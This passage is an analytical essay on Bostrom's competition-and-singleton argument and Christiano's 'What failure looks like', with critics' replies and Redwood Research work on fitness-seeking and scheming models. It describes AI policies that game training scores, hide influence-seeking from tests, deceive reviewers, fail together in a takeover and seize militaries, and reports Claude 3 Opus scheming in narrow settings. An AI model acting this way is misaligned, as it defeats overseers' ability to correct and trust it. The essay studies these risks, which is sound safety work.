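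Bostrom presents these only as reasons to doubt that the things people value would survive. Scott Alexander made a stronger claim in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a response to Bostrom's later book. He was "pretty sure" that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other necessarily strips away everything that isn't maximally productive. That would be true only if competition never slackened and art and love never gave a mind a net advantage. Bostrom's argument needs neither assumption because it claims less, but for the same reason it doesn't show how likely the loss is.

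### What it means to lose the competition

Bostrom gives a reason why a falling share should matter, which the simple growth model leaves out. He calls agents eudaemonic if they keep consciousness and pursuits valued for their own sake, and he distinguishes two ways competitors could beat them. Eudaemonic agents could run out of resources and die out, as less efficient species usually do. Or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks.

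Bostrom considers a dwindling share a disaster too. The more efficient agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Property rights might protect what eudaemonic agents already own, but most of the universe has no owner yet, and the efficient agents would get there first. On this point he cites another of Hanson's papers, on races to colonise space.

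Bostrom's premise is partly physical and partly moral. The physical part, that resources run out in the long run, is hard to deny, but the moral part, that an unused opportunity counts as a disaster, is easier to reject. Someone who cares mainly about how existing people and their children fare could see nothing terrible in eudaemonic agents growing six times richer while their share of resources collapses. Bostrom also allows for an exception, in which unconscious robots that own property might create so much wealth that eudaemonic agents end up with more than they would have had alone. He judges an outcome by the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, so he doesn't want to get rid of all other agents.

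### Why keeping bad variants out fails

If eudaemonic agents would lose an open competition, they can try to prevent fitter rivals from appearing, or they can change what makes an agent fit. Bostrom rejects prevention as the main strategy.

Copying errors are easier to prevent than other sources of variation. Uploads could check each copy against the original before running it, and designers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would wreck it. But new variants also arise when minds recombine modules, add abilities, learn, mature or pick up ideas. A mind with no urge to multiply may acquire one later. To rule this out, a society might have to ban experimentation, enhancement and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

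The starting population is a bigger problem. Bostrom thinks that at least some people alive now would copy themselves in large numbers if they could, and would give up leisure to get ahead. Perfect copying makes this worse because it also preserves the fast-growing type. He sees no way to make such people disappear that is both practical and ethical. He thinks narrower measures might still be worthwhile, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values. But on this argument, it wouldn't be enough for most AI systems to have good goals if a few faster-growing ones did not.

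### Why control needs a singleton

The other option is to change which agents prosper. Laws and customs already do this by accident in any society, and Bostrom proposes doing it deliberately. A government could ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but a ban would often rule out the most efficient way to do a job. He prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would then continue where it is most profitable, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

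Bostrom doubts it would be enough for people who value art and friendship to pay for them without a subsidy, as an economist might suggest. Agents who grow very powerful might steal from the others or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Values may also drift over long periods, and eudaemonic life will slowly die out unless as many agents return to it as leave it. Finally, the long-run survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may all want it to exist in the far future, but no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so each person spends the money on something else.

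The paper's argument depends on the claim that no local government can solve the problem. Suppose there are two blocs of equal size, and one taxes outsourcing, which lowers its growth by two percentage points a year. After a century the other bloc will be e², or about 7.4, times as large, and the taxing bloc will hold 12% of the total. The tax stops selection among the agents inside the bloc, but not selection between the blocs. The taxing bloc can give up its policy, or keep it and become marginal. Bostrom adds that if its leaders foresee this, they may cut back the policy at once, so the effects of selection can appear before selection has had time to act. If fast copying produced the same growth gap every month instead of every year, the taxing bloc would fall to 12% in a hundred months.

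A singleton has no outside competitor, so it can adopt policies that slow its growth. It would still have to keep its colonies loyal over cosmic distances. Bostrom suggests giving every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require the coloniser's offspring to share that desire.

The step depends on the protection of eudaemonic life putting a bloc at a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom recognises that a bloc made more productive by this protection would have nothing to fear from its rivals. The step also depends on larger blocs having power over smaller ones. Assadi (2025), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, argues that world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, stop competitive pressures. World government fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but a strong advantage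 for defenders does not. Multilateral coordination fits if it is lasting and binding, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton.

If the taxing bloc could hold off an attacker fifty times its size, it could keep its policy even as its share of the total fell to 12% after one century and 2% after two. It would lose the race for unclaimed resources, which Bostrom would count as a disaster, but it would not die out. The claim that only a singleton can control evolution is therefore convincing if the aim is to keep a large share of the future, but too strong if the aim is to survive.

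### The same argument in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. Some people hoped that a society of AI systems would keep each of its members in check, and he thought a multipolar world might also arise without being planned. He reused much of the 2004 paper with little change, including the outsourcers, the home-knitted cardigans and the argument about planets. The economics before those passages and the account after them of how a singleton might form are mostly new. He started from an economy like Hanson's, with little regulation, secure property and a fairly rapid arrival of cheap digital minds. He explained in a note that he chose this case because it is the easiest to analyse with standard economics, and that it isn't necessarily the most likely.

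Bostrom compares human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of the displaced horses to meatpackers. If machines can do almost any job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, wages will fall below human subsistence, by the mechanism that Hanson described. Some customers may still prefer human athletes, artists or lovers. The American horse population later recovered to almost 10 million, because richer people took up riding for pleasure. But the recovery depended on the lack of a perfect substitute, and Bostrom expects that cheap mechanical horses with the right feel and smell would reduce demand again.

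Unlike horses, humans own capital and can organise politically. About 30% of world income has gone to owners of capital and 70% to workers. If machines do all the work and count as capital, the owners' share approaches 100% of a vastly larger economy, and even small savings can become a fortune. But many people have no savings, and even in Denmark and Sweden 30% report that they owe more than they own. Governments could support people without savings. Bostrom calculated that a pension of $90,000 a year for seven billion people would cost ten times the world's annual output at the time. After two more centuries of growth at the twentieth century's pace, it would cost about 3% of output, and an intelligence explosion might produce that growth much sooner.

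The long-run danger is population growth. In 2004 Bostrom had warned that a guaranteed income for uploads would quickly go bankrupt if they could copy themselves freely. In the book he uses a model of clans that own property and set their own policies to explain the problem. Some clans spend what they have and end up destitute. Others multiply without limit until their members are so poor that deaths almost match births. Clans that grow more slowly than their capital get richer per head. As long as each clan keeps its own property, poverty is confined to the clans whose policies cause it. If a government redistributes wealth to everyone who exists, the fastest-growing clans use up the other clans' savings too, and in the limit everyone lives at subsistence.

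Secure property doesn't end selection either, because selection then favours whoever saves most. Bostrom expected the economy to fall gradually into the hands of "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge". Machines might also earn higher returns than people, since a skilled investor finds better uses for money. The human share of wealth would then shrink towards zero, though the absolute amount people owned could still grow. If people could make an AI do exactly what they wanted, the gap in returns would disappear, because anyone could have a machine manage their savings.

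### The lives of working digital minds

Digital workers might vastly outnumber humans, so their welfare could matter more than anything else in such a world. Bostrom thinks it would make little difference whether they were slaves or free, because at subsistence wages neither would have anything left over. If regulation pushed wages higher, investors would copy workers willing to hand the surplus back. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 18* called this fanciful because a worker near subsistence has almost nothing to give. That is true, but Bostrom was describing workers paid above subsistence.

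Many of these workers would last only a day, like the spurs in Hanson's later book. A trained shop assistant may only need to remember the last twenty minutes, though someone writing a book would need a longer memory. Trainers might spend years on one template and then make millions of copies of it a day. Employers in sensitive fields would reset their workers often so that they had no time to conspire.

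Hanson later argued that most emulations would think it good to be an emulation. Bostrom leaves the question open, because emulations' moods would be adjustable and their owners would choose whichever mood earned the most. The era might be close to paradise if joyful eagerness works best in most jobs, but it could be worse than any poverty in history if an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes works better. He thinks people's moderate happiness today is a poor guide to how emulations would feel. Cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it showed others that a person was doing well, and that advantage may not carry over to software.

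Bostrom expects the emulation era to be short, since huge numbers of fast emulated researchers would be working on better AI. He then returns to the outsourcing scenario and gives its result the name that stuck, a "Disneyland without children". He adds that the loss of consciousness is most plausible for AI, because designers might give it a structure quite unlike a human mind. This matters now that AI has arrived before emulations, because an AI built from scratch might never have been conscious, whereas in the 2004 version consciousness could disappear only after competition had taken human minds apart.

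### How a singleton might form after the transition

In chapter 11, Bostrom considers how a world with several superintelligent powers might turn into a singleton. He does not repeat the argument that only a singleton can control evolution.

A further technological breakthrough could let one project dominate. Two projects might reach superintelligence three days apart, too close together for either to dominate the other. If research then ran a thousand times faster than before, those three days would equal about eight years of research at the old pace. That might be enough for the leader to reach the next breakthrough alone, for instance from emulations to self-improving AI. The advantage disappears if the other project can copy discoveries as fast as the leader makes them.

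Growth in the size of organisations might also end a multipolar outcome. Bostrom draws on Carl Shulman's 2010 argument that selection among emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for their clan. Large firms and states waste effort on office politics and supervision because their members have their own aims. A superorganism would avoid most of that waste and could grow much larger. Copying alone wouldn't produce such loyalty, since each copy of a selfish person would pursue its own interests, so someone would have to give all the members the same goal.

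The remaining route is a treaty. Superintelligent powers would gain a great deal by avoiding wars and arms races, but they would have to check that nobody cheats. Lie detectors could help, unless a leader orders subordinates to cheat and then erases the memory of giving the order. An agency that enforced a treaty covering vital interests would have to be stronger than any country that signed it, so it would be a singleton.

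### Would people with capital end up poor?

In the book's bleakest picture of human life, most people live idly on tiny savings or subsidies, surrounded by medicine and technology they can't afford. In the extreme case they shrink to barely conscious brains in vats, because that is the cheapest way to stay eligible for a pension. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, wrote in *Superintelligence 18* that this didn't seem especially likely. She pointed out that, by Bostrom's own reasoning, humans would do well if they had some capital, didn't lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvring, and didn't multiply too much. She thought these risks weren't so large.

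Grace's claim about population will hold for a long time. If humans doubled their numbers every 25 years, the population would grow by 2.8% a year, while output in Hanson's cautious model of an economy with machine workers grows by 45% a year. Population could catch up with human wealth only after economic growth had slowed drastically. Bostrom also considers a constant human population a reasonable assumption for short timescales. The same world could therefore have Grace's comfortable investors at first and Bostrom's poor pensioners later.

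Grace's doubt is weaker on property. In a note in the book that credits Shulman, Bostrom considered a digital society that runs a thousand times faster than human life. Someone who hopes to live another fifty years would need its political order to hold for 50,000 digital years. If the risk of catastrophe were only 0.01% per digital year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be less than 1%. Like Caplan's later calculation, this assumes that the risk never falls. Bostrom concluded that humans would need a more stable digital order, perhaps a singleton that gradually became more secure. Grace gave no reason to think that property would stay safe for that long.

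Even if she is right about people with capital, those who start with nothing are still exposed, and her objection doesn't apply to the digital workers.

### When weaker agents can make binding deals

Other readers of the same post tried to find a way to avoid mass poverty without a singleton. One proposed that the law should treat a mind and all its copies as a single citizen, with fixed votes and a basic income. That citizen would have to support any further copies. This is close to Bostrom's clans with secure property. Another reader replied in *Superintelligence 18* that less efficient citizens would have to defend their resources against more efficient ones, who might attack by military, political or technical means. An authority strong enough to prevent this everywhere would itself be a singleton.

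The 2004 paper contains a better challenge to its own argument, in a section that Bostrom called a "detour". Ecologists expect that when two species compete for one niche, the less efficient one will die out. But plants and animals can't negotiate. Advanced agents might be able to prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. If a war for resources broke out, rival coalitions would bargain for the support of agents who hadn't yet chosen a side. Some eudaemonic agents might join the eventual winners on favorable terms, and they would then be permanently safe because nobody could leave the alliance.

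Bostrom concedes more here than the word "detour" suggests. If such deals are possible, an agent's survival depends on what it can offer when the alliances form, not only on its efficiency. Humans would presumably have most to offer early on, while they still own most of the wealth. Bostrom keeps his conclusion because the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and people would lose less by creating one without a war. But competition could then produce the singleton that brings it under control, which one would not expect from the comparison with ecology.

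By 2014 Bostrom had noticed that binding commitments can also prevent an agreement. If a deal needs everyone's consent and one party irrevocably commits to refusing anything less than 99% of the gains, the others must choose between 1% and nothing. If they have already committed to rejecting unfair offers, there is no agreement, and there may be a war. Bostrom hoped negotiators would settle on some obvious standard of fairness, but he didn't claim to know that they would.

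### The risk of permanent tyranny

A singleton can protect eudaemonic life because it has no rivals, but for the same reason nobody could correct it. Bostrom discussed this risk in the 2005 essay that defined the term. When a single state fails today, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run countries can serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these outside checks, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* quotes Shulman on how a government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one carefully tested loyal emulation, and replace each copy before its opinions drifted. Shulman noted that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

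Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders, which would reduce the danger. This would help only while the singleton stayed good. He also thought people might hardly notice a singleton in daily life. But a singleton that controls evolution must decide what kinds of mind people may create, and how many, and in a world of uploads those decisions would affect nearly everyone.

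If a permanent tyranny and an evolutionary loss of everything valuable are equally bad, a singleton reduces the danger only when it is less likely to become a tyranny than free competition is to end in that loss. Bostrom estimated neither probability. He wrote that even if only a singleton could prevent the catastrophe, which policies to promote now would be a separate question. His argument therefore describes what controlling evolution would require, but doesn't show that anyone should try to build a world government.

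### Bostrom's answers to the five questions

More things vary in Bostrom's account than in Hanson's. Uploads differ in how much they want to multiply, as Hanson's emulations do, but minds also differ in their basic structure, and clans and states differ in their policies. Competitors may copy a whole mind, a single module or a form of organisation. Markets select among these variants, as does force where property is insecure. Rivalry between states can undo what any one state has done to restrain its own market.

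Selection could be extremely fast. In 2004 Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days or less, and in his 2014 book he wrote of minutes. A type that starts as one in a million and doubles daily, while the rest of the population stays constant, reaches half the population in twenty days. In practice the copies would soon fill all available hardware, as he noted in the book. After that, a lineage could grow only as fast as it built new machines or took over other people's. These speeds describe how fast selection would spread the urge to multiply. He gave no estimate of how quickly minds would break up into modules or lose their capacity for enjoyment.

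Bostrom's remedy in 2004 was a singleton that uses taxes, subsidies and some bans to keep eudaemonic life competitive. In his 2014 book, he concluded that a multipolar world would not guarantee a good outcome and would leave the problem of controlling AI unsolved. He spent the next chapter on how to give a single superintelligent AI the right values.

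## Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems, 2019

Bostrom feared that competition would wear away everything people value. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, thought at first that it might not. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) called the usual picture of a slide towards cutthroat competition "essentially mistaken". In 2019 he described how people might still lose control of the future. The two texts conflict less than they seem to, because the essay is about machines that faithfully carry their makers' values forward, while the later story is about what could happen if nobody knows how to build such machines.

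### Why selection might favour patience

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first will also gather resources now and use them for its goal later, because otherwise its rival would take all the land and energy. Christiano concluded that agents who plan well behave in much the same way while they compete, whatever they want in the end, so selection doesn't favor one agent's values over another's.

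Christiano gave two reasons why evolution hasn't worked like this so far. Animals rarely plan for distant outcomes, so the ones that did well had direct urges to feed, fight and breed. Humans plan better but pass on their values badly. Children grow up with values of their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire from the general public, so its staff's views gradually replace the founder's. Machines that planned over long periods and copied their values exactly would have neither problem.

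Selection would then favour patience. Patient investors earn more and end up with most of the wealth. People who care what government looks like in a hundred years will work on that while others try to win today's votes. Christiano expected the most influential values in a thousand years to be those of people who already care about what happens that far ahead.

Hanson had reached a similar result in 1994, when he predicted that selection among emulations would favour the best long-run return on wealth. Bostrom's misers under the bridge win for the same reason, but his version is gloomier because they never spend their wealth. Christiano's altruists do spend eventually, but he didn't explain when they could afford to. If two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year, but one spends a fifth of its earnings on making people happy, that group will hold only 27% of the total after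 a century. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) makes the general point with the example of someone who promotes the colour purple, which doesn't help that person's lineage unless purple also helps the lineage reproduce. Selection may therefore leave patient agents' values unchanged, but they can act on those values only when competition weakens or when they hold something their rivals can't take.

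Christiano also had to guess what patient people want. He thought a future built on humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse by his own standards than one built on his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted basing this mostly on academics and intellectuals. He shared Bostrom's worry that most resources might support automation that experiences nothing. He relied on altruists rather than self-interest to prevent this, and thought altruists could produce most of the value in the world even with 1% of its resources. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later critique, breaks his case into three premises and argues that too many unknown factors interact for anyone to put a precise probability on a good future.

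### Copying a rival's plan

In 2019 Christiano named a version of this reasoning the strategy-stealing assumption. The term comes from game theory. In some symmetric games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If they did, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

Christiano's assumption is looser than this proof. He assumes that anyone can turn a good plan for shaping the distant future into a plan for gaining flexible influence, which they can later use for any purpose. Suppose an AI with inhuman goals controls 1% of the world's resources, and ninety-nine groups of people control 1% each. If every group can do whatever the AI does, none of them should expect to fall behind it, and people should end up with about 99% of the future.

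Christiano proposed the assumption partly to look for ways it could fail, and a failure of alignment seemed to him the most obvious one. People can copy an AI's plan only with help from machines about as capable as that AI. If all such machines have goals of their own, people can't rely on them for that help.

One reader pointed out a problem that would remain even if AIs were obedient. An AI that respects its user's short-term wishes can't easily follow a plan the user doesn't understand, while an AI with its own goals can follow any plan it finds. The more subtle the winning plans are, the greater the disadvantage for people. People also need clean air and food, so a rival that needs neither can threaten them in ways they can't return. Bostrom's bloc that taxed outsourcing had the same handicap, since it made sacrifices to protect something its competitor could ignore.

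### Part I: getting what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) describes two ways people could lose control if they fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. His story assumes that AI has spread widely through the economy before anything goes badly wrong. He thought the familiar image of a single malicious AI surprising its creators was probably wrong. Zack Davis, a reader on LessWrong, called Part I "a dark mirror" of the 2013 essay.

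Part I contrasts goals that people can measure quickly with goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make a good leader, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than crime itself, and easier to raise people's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals.

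Christiano expected companies, police forces and legislatures to use this power to raise their scores on the measures they already use. Profit would at first be a fair guide to value for customers, but eventually the easiest way to raise it would be to manipulate customers and capture regulators. Investors who tried to use their profits to change the world would end up with advisers who only persuaded them that they had succeeded. For a while people would notice such problems and improve the measures. But the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning and have to be found by trial and error, which also needs a measurable target. Christiano called the result "going out with a whimper", because there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

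In this account, selection acts on tactics, since a company keeps whatever raises profit. The outcome doesn't require any human or machine to want power. Selection also acts on states, though Christiano gave this only a sentence, writing that some states might slow down but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Bostrom had made the same argument about rival blocs.

A small calculation shows what the argument in Part I requires. Suppose police can try many tactics, each of which changes reported crime partly by preventing crime and partly by discouraging people from reporting it. The two effects are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. The prevention effect has a standard deviation of one unit, and the reporting effect has a standard deviation of three. If the police try ten tactics and keep the one with the best figures, reported crime falls on average by 4.9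 units, of which 0.5 is crime prevented. If they try a thousand, it falls by 10.2 units, of which 1.0 is crime prevented. Trying more tactics therefore makes the statistics much more misleading, but it also reduces crime further.

More powerful search therefore makes things worse only if something else happens too. Discouraging reports might itself do harm, take effort away from prevention, or leave people unable to see that anything needs fixing. Christiano relied mainly on the last of these. The researcher Ben Garfinkel raised a historical doubt on this point, noting that people have used more and more proxies since the industrial revolution, and pursued them harder, while life has generally improved. That record is good evidence against a quick decline, but weaker evidence about a world in which people can no longer check the proxies themselves.

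Others questioned whether the problem had much to do with AI. Tobias Baumann pointed out that organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent machine should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that advanced AI need not have this weakness, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with current methods, which mostly consist of trying things and doing more of what works. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected people to solve Part I by default, because they would also use AI to improve their own reasoning.

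### Part II: patterns that expand their own influence

Part II concerns what training produces. Christiano began by claiming that some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucracies and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence. Once such a pattern appears, it can come to dominate a large system unless competitors or deliberate efforts hold it back.

Training tries out enormous numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. A good score is a way to gain influence, so the scoring rule can't distinguish a policy that seeks influence from one that does what its makers intended. Years later, Christiano gave an example to a reader who found the original reasoning circular. A capable policy that wants paperclips in the distant future can work out that a policy with a poor score won't survive training, so it does the task well. The training procedure then rewards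 it exactly as it would reward a policy that cared about the task.

Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. Many different goals give a policy a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that such policies might be common. On the other hand, training changes policies gradually, so a policy might acquire roughly the right goal while it is still too simple for influence-seeking to help its score. But if that goal is slightly wrong when the policy becomes more sophisticated, a little more influence-seeking would raise the score just as effectively as a better understanding of the goal. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to avoid it.

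Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, suggested a reason for some optimism. A policy that works out how to gain influence has to do more computing than one that only does its job, so a penalty on computing might eliminate it. The size of the second policy's advantage is unknown, and it shrinks as computing gets cheaper.

Developers would test their systems, but Christiano worried that if they give more influence to systems that seem safe, seeming safe becomes the best way to gain influence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems seek influence, and 90 of those behave badly when tested while 10 hide it. Removing the 90 cuts the share of influence-seekers from 10% to about 1%, but a second test of the same kind removes none of the rest, because they can all pass it. If developers also train on the test results, they may teach some of the 90 to hide their influence-seeking.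 Christiano's claim that careless testing can make matters worse depends on this training, because testing alone reduces the number of influence-seekers in this example.

Christiano compared efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system. They work only while the suppressors can outthink the influence-seekers. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the suppression too, and training may produce influence-seekers among those automated systems as well.

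In an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano gave a plainer version of this account. He asked listeners to imagine ten bad employees for every human being, all of them caring only about their performance reviews. Such employees can do a great deal of good work. If one fakes this week's figures and the employer finds out the week after, the employer can start to reward conduct that still looks good a month later. Lengthening the review period in this way fixes every failure except an irreversible one, in which the employees deceive everyone permanently or take over the reviews. By then, the people checking on AI systems would be relying on other AI systems that also want good reviews.

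### Why the systems might all fail together

Early on, influence-seeking systems would gain influence by being useful. Systems would occasionally fail, for example when an automated company takes the money and runs. Christiano expected people to understand the danger in general but to struggle to say how large it was, and to put off expensive precautions until they had a clear warning. If people dealt well with small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one.

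In Christiano's account, society would eventually depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system might gain more from a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. Christiano thought the catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off others. He called this "going out with a bang", but he also described a quiet version in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

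Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that the systems would turn against humans together. Those with the most influence have the most to lose, so they might police one another. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day and the world might not recover, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and regular contributor to LessWrong, answered that a correlated betrayal doesn't require much coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized territory for themselves without a grand agreement. Dai thought today's leaders refrain because a coup would gain them little that they don't already have.

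Both comparisons support the conclusion that the danger depends on what each system could gain by acting when others do. Ngo thought a joint takeover would be hard for systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. The following year he reread the post, found its account of the cascade too vague to distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones, and lowered his confidence in it. The criticism is fair, because Christiano explained how influence-seekers might arise in far more detail than how they would win.

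Carl Shulman, whose work on superorganisms Bostrom had used, thought Christiano's mild wording misled readers. A Vox write-up had taken "influence" to mean persuasion. Shulman explained that the argument was about selection, in which systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to do so unless someone removes them. He added that by the end of the story these systems would control every army that mattered. Christiano agreed that he had not made the end state clear, and said that control of the military was a central example of influence. But he placed the decisive moment earlier, when people lose the ability to correct course, and thought robot armies might follow within about a year.

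Shulman also doubted that the world described in Part I could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who could no longer do this would soon lose everything else. He could imagine one stable mixture, in which AI systems take over the United States and China, Japan's AI systems stay under human control, and all three states survive. Christiano expected people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. His story described the most likely way to fail, and he thought the most likely failures were near misses.

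Dai listed several other dangers, including a push towards a single power. AI systems could avoid the difficulties humans have in working together, for instance by becoming copies of each other. A country that let one AI run its whole economy would then outcompete countries that kept their firms separate. Christiano treated this as making his scenario worse without changing its outline.

### Hanson's objection from agency

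In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson read Christiano's story as an extreme case of a problem economists have studied for decades, in which a principal hires an agent but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can therefore earn more than the minimum it would have accepted, and economists call the surplus an agency rent. Hanson expected these rents to grow roughly in step with the benefits of AI. He knew of nothing in the literature to suggest that smarter agents are worse for their principals, let alone catastrophically worse. He suggested that a twelve-year-old king who needs advisers is probably better off with clever ones.

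Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with historical examples in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the uncle who was his official protector. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study settings where courts punish gross betrayal, and that nobody can count on such punishment with powerful AI. A reader objected that he had chosen his examples selectively. Nobody in the exchange offered the useful comparison, which would be whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult ones.

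Christiano's own answer reintroduced competition. The young king suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, he has to defer to his own advisers more and more, until the contest between the kingdoms is too complicated for him to follow. Here the loss comes from rivalry between principals, and it would occur even if no adviser were unusually greedy.

Christiano also objected that the standard models assume a perfectly rational principal. Hanson replied that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent and don't show huge extra rents. Another reader asked which ones. Hanson linked three papers, but the reader found that they limited the agent instead, or limited both equally. In 2020 the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature and consulted several economists who study contracts. They found only two papers in which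 the principal was less rational than the agent, so both sides had little economic research to draw on for the case that matters most for AI.

Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson had misunderstood what the story claims. They asked Christiano whether it implied enormous rents, and he said no. Ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively richer, giving humanity a competitor for the first time. People might be wealthier than ever and still lose their influence over the future, and they care about their share of influence as well as their income.

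These illustrative figures show how this could happen. Humans own everything at first and earn 10% a year on it. Each year they spend half of those earnings and lose 1% of their wealth to AI systems as rents. The AI systems also earn 10% and save all of it. After about 32 years, the AI systems own half of everything, and humans are more than three and a half times as rich as at the start. If humans spent none of their earnings, it would take 69 years for the AI systems to own half. The result requires AI systems that can hold property and keep it. Carlier and Davidson noted that some systems will be switched off after use.

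Competition could also shrink the rents. Dai pointed out that agents should bid against one another until no rents remain, and Carlier and Davidson withdrew their statement that agents inevitably earn them. They still expected some rents, because perfect competition is rare. Copying makes it easy to add rival AI workers, but copies of one model with the same hidden aim may not compete as separate people would.

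Hanson was not persuaded. He complained that people can accuse any economic theory of resting on unproven assumptions, and said those who think AI is a special case should build a model that shows it. The demand is reasonable, but the lack of a model counts against his confidence as much as theirs. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses his framing for a purpose closer to Christiano's. It treats scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue their own goals, as a principal-agent problem that economists already have tools to study.

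Hanson also wrote in his reply that it was an old worry that AI systems might earn more than humans and come to own most capital, and that he took Christiano to mean something else. Christiano answered that his outcome didn't differ much from the old worry. If so, his story ends in the dwindling share that Bostrom had described in 2004, and Christiano added an account of how AI systems come to have different goals from people.

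### What recent models show

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that training could plausibly produce such motives because they are simple, and because a system that has them doesn't need to reason about how a good score might serve some distant goal.

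Christiano's paperclip policy needs that extra reasoning. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls such a policy a schemer and suggests a test that could help distinguish it from a system that only wants reward. In the test, developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A system that wants reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the behaviour out. A system that wants lasting influence is more likely to refuse and keep its aims hidden.

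Existing examples of scheming are narrow. According to the same essay, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, rarely schemes, but does so for animal welfare in certain settings that involve animals and for long-run harmlessness in certain others. Anthropic researchers also produced a model that cared about cheating on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

This evidence supports Christiano's claim that training can favour unintended motives because they score well. It gives much less support to the claim that those motives aim at lasting influence. Current models are more like the employees in his 2021 version, who care only about their reviews, than the influence-seekers of 2019. Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in many ways, but thinks they could still end human control. Motives may also change after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection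 model* warns that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI might revise its aims by reflecting on them.

### Christiano's answers to the five questions

Tactics for reaching a measured target vary in Part I, and policies vary in Part II. An organisation copies a tactic by repeating what worked. Training carries a policy forward from one adjustment to the next, and developers can then copy the finished system exactly. A scoring rule is the main selector, followed by the developers and customers who decide which systems to trust. Profit and rivalry between states also drive selection, mainly in Part I.

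Christiano did not say how fast influence-seeking would spread. In the Filan interview he guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in one to five years, so the whole process might take less time than one of Hanson's slower traits would need to spread.

Christiano's main remedy was to solve intent alignment. He also mentioned relying less on brittle automation and using training methods that make the reasoning that emerges easier for people to understand. He did not propose a tax or a world government.

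The remedy suggests that Christiano was thinking chiefly of selection within training, and his replies confirm it. When a reader assumed that an AI would seek influence as a means to the goal its makers had set, he answered that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system "by virtue of selection within that process". He still meant the argument to be general. *What failure looks like* states that the concern is the same whether the reasoning takes place in a single computer or across "a whole economy of interacting agents", and that in a fast takeoff the same problems would arise inside one laboratory. Part II therefore doesn't need a multipolar world. A single system could contain the original problem, though many competing systems give influence-seekers more openings and make a joint failure harder to stop.

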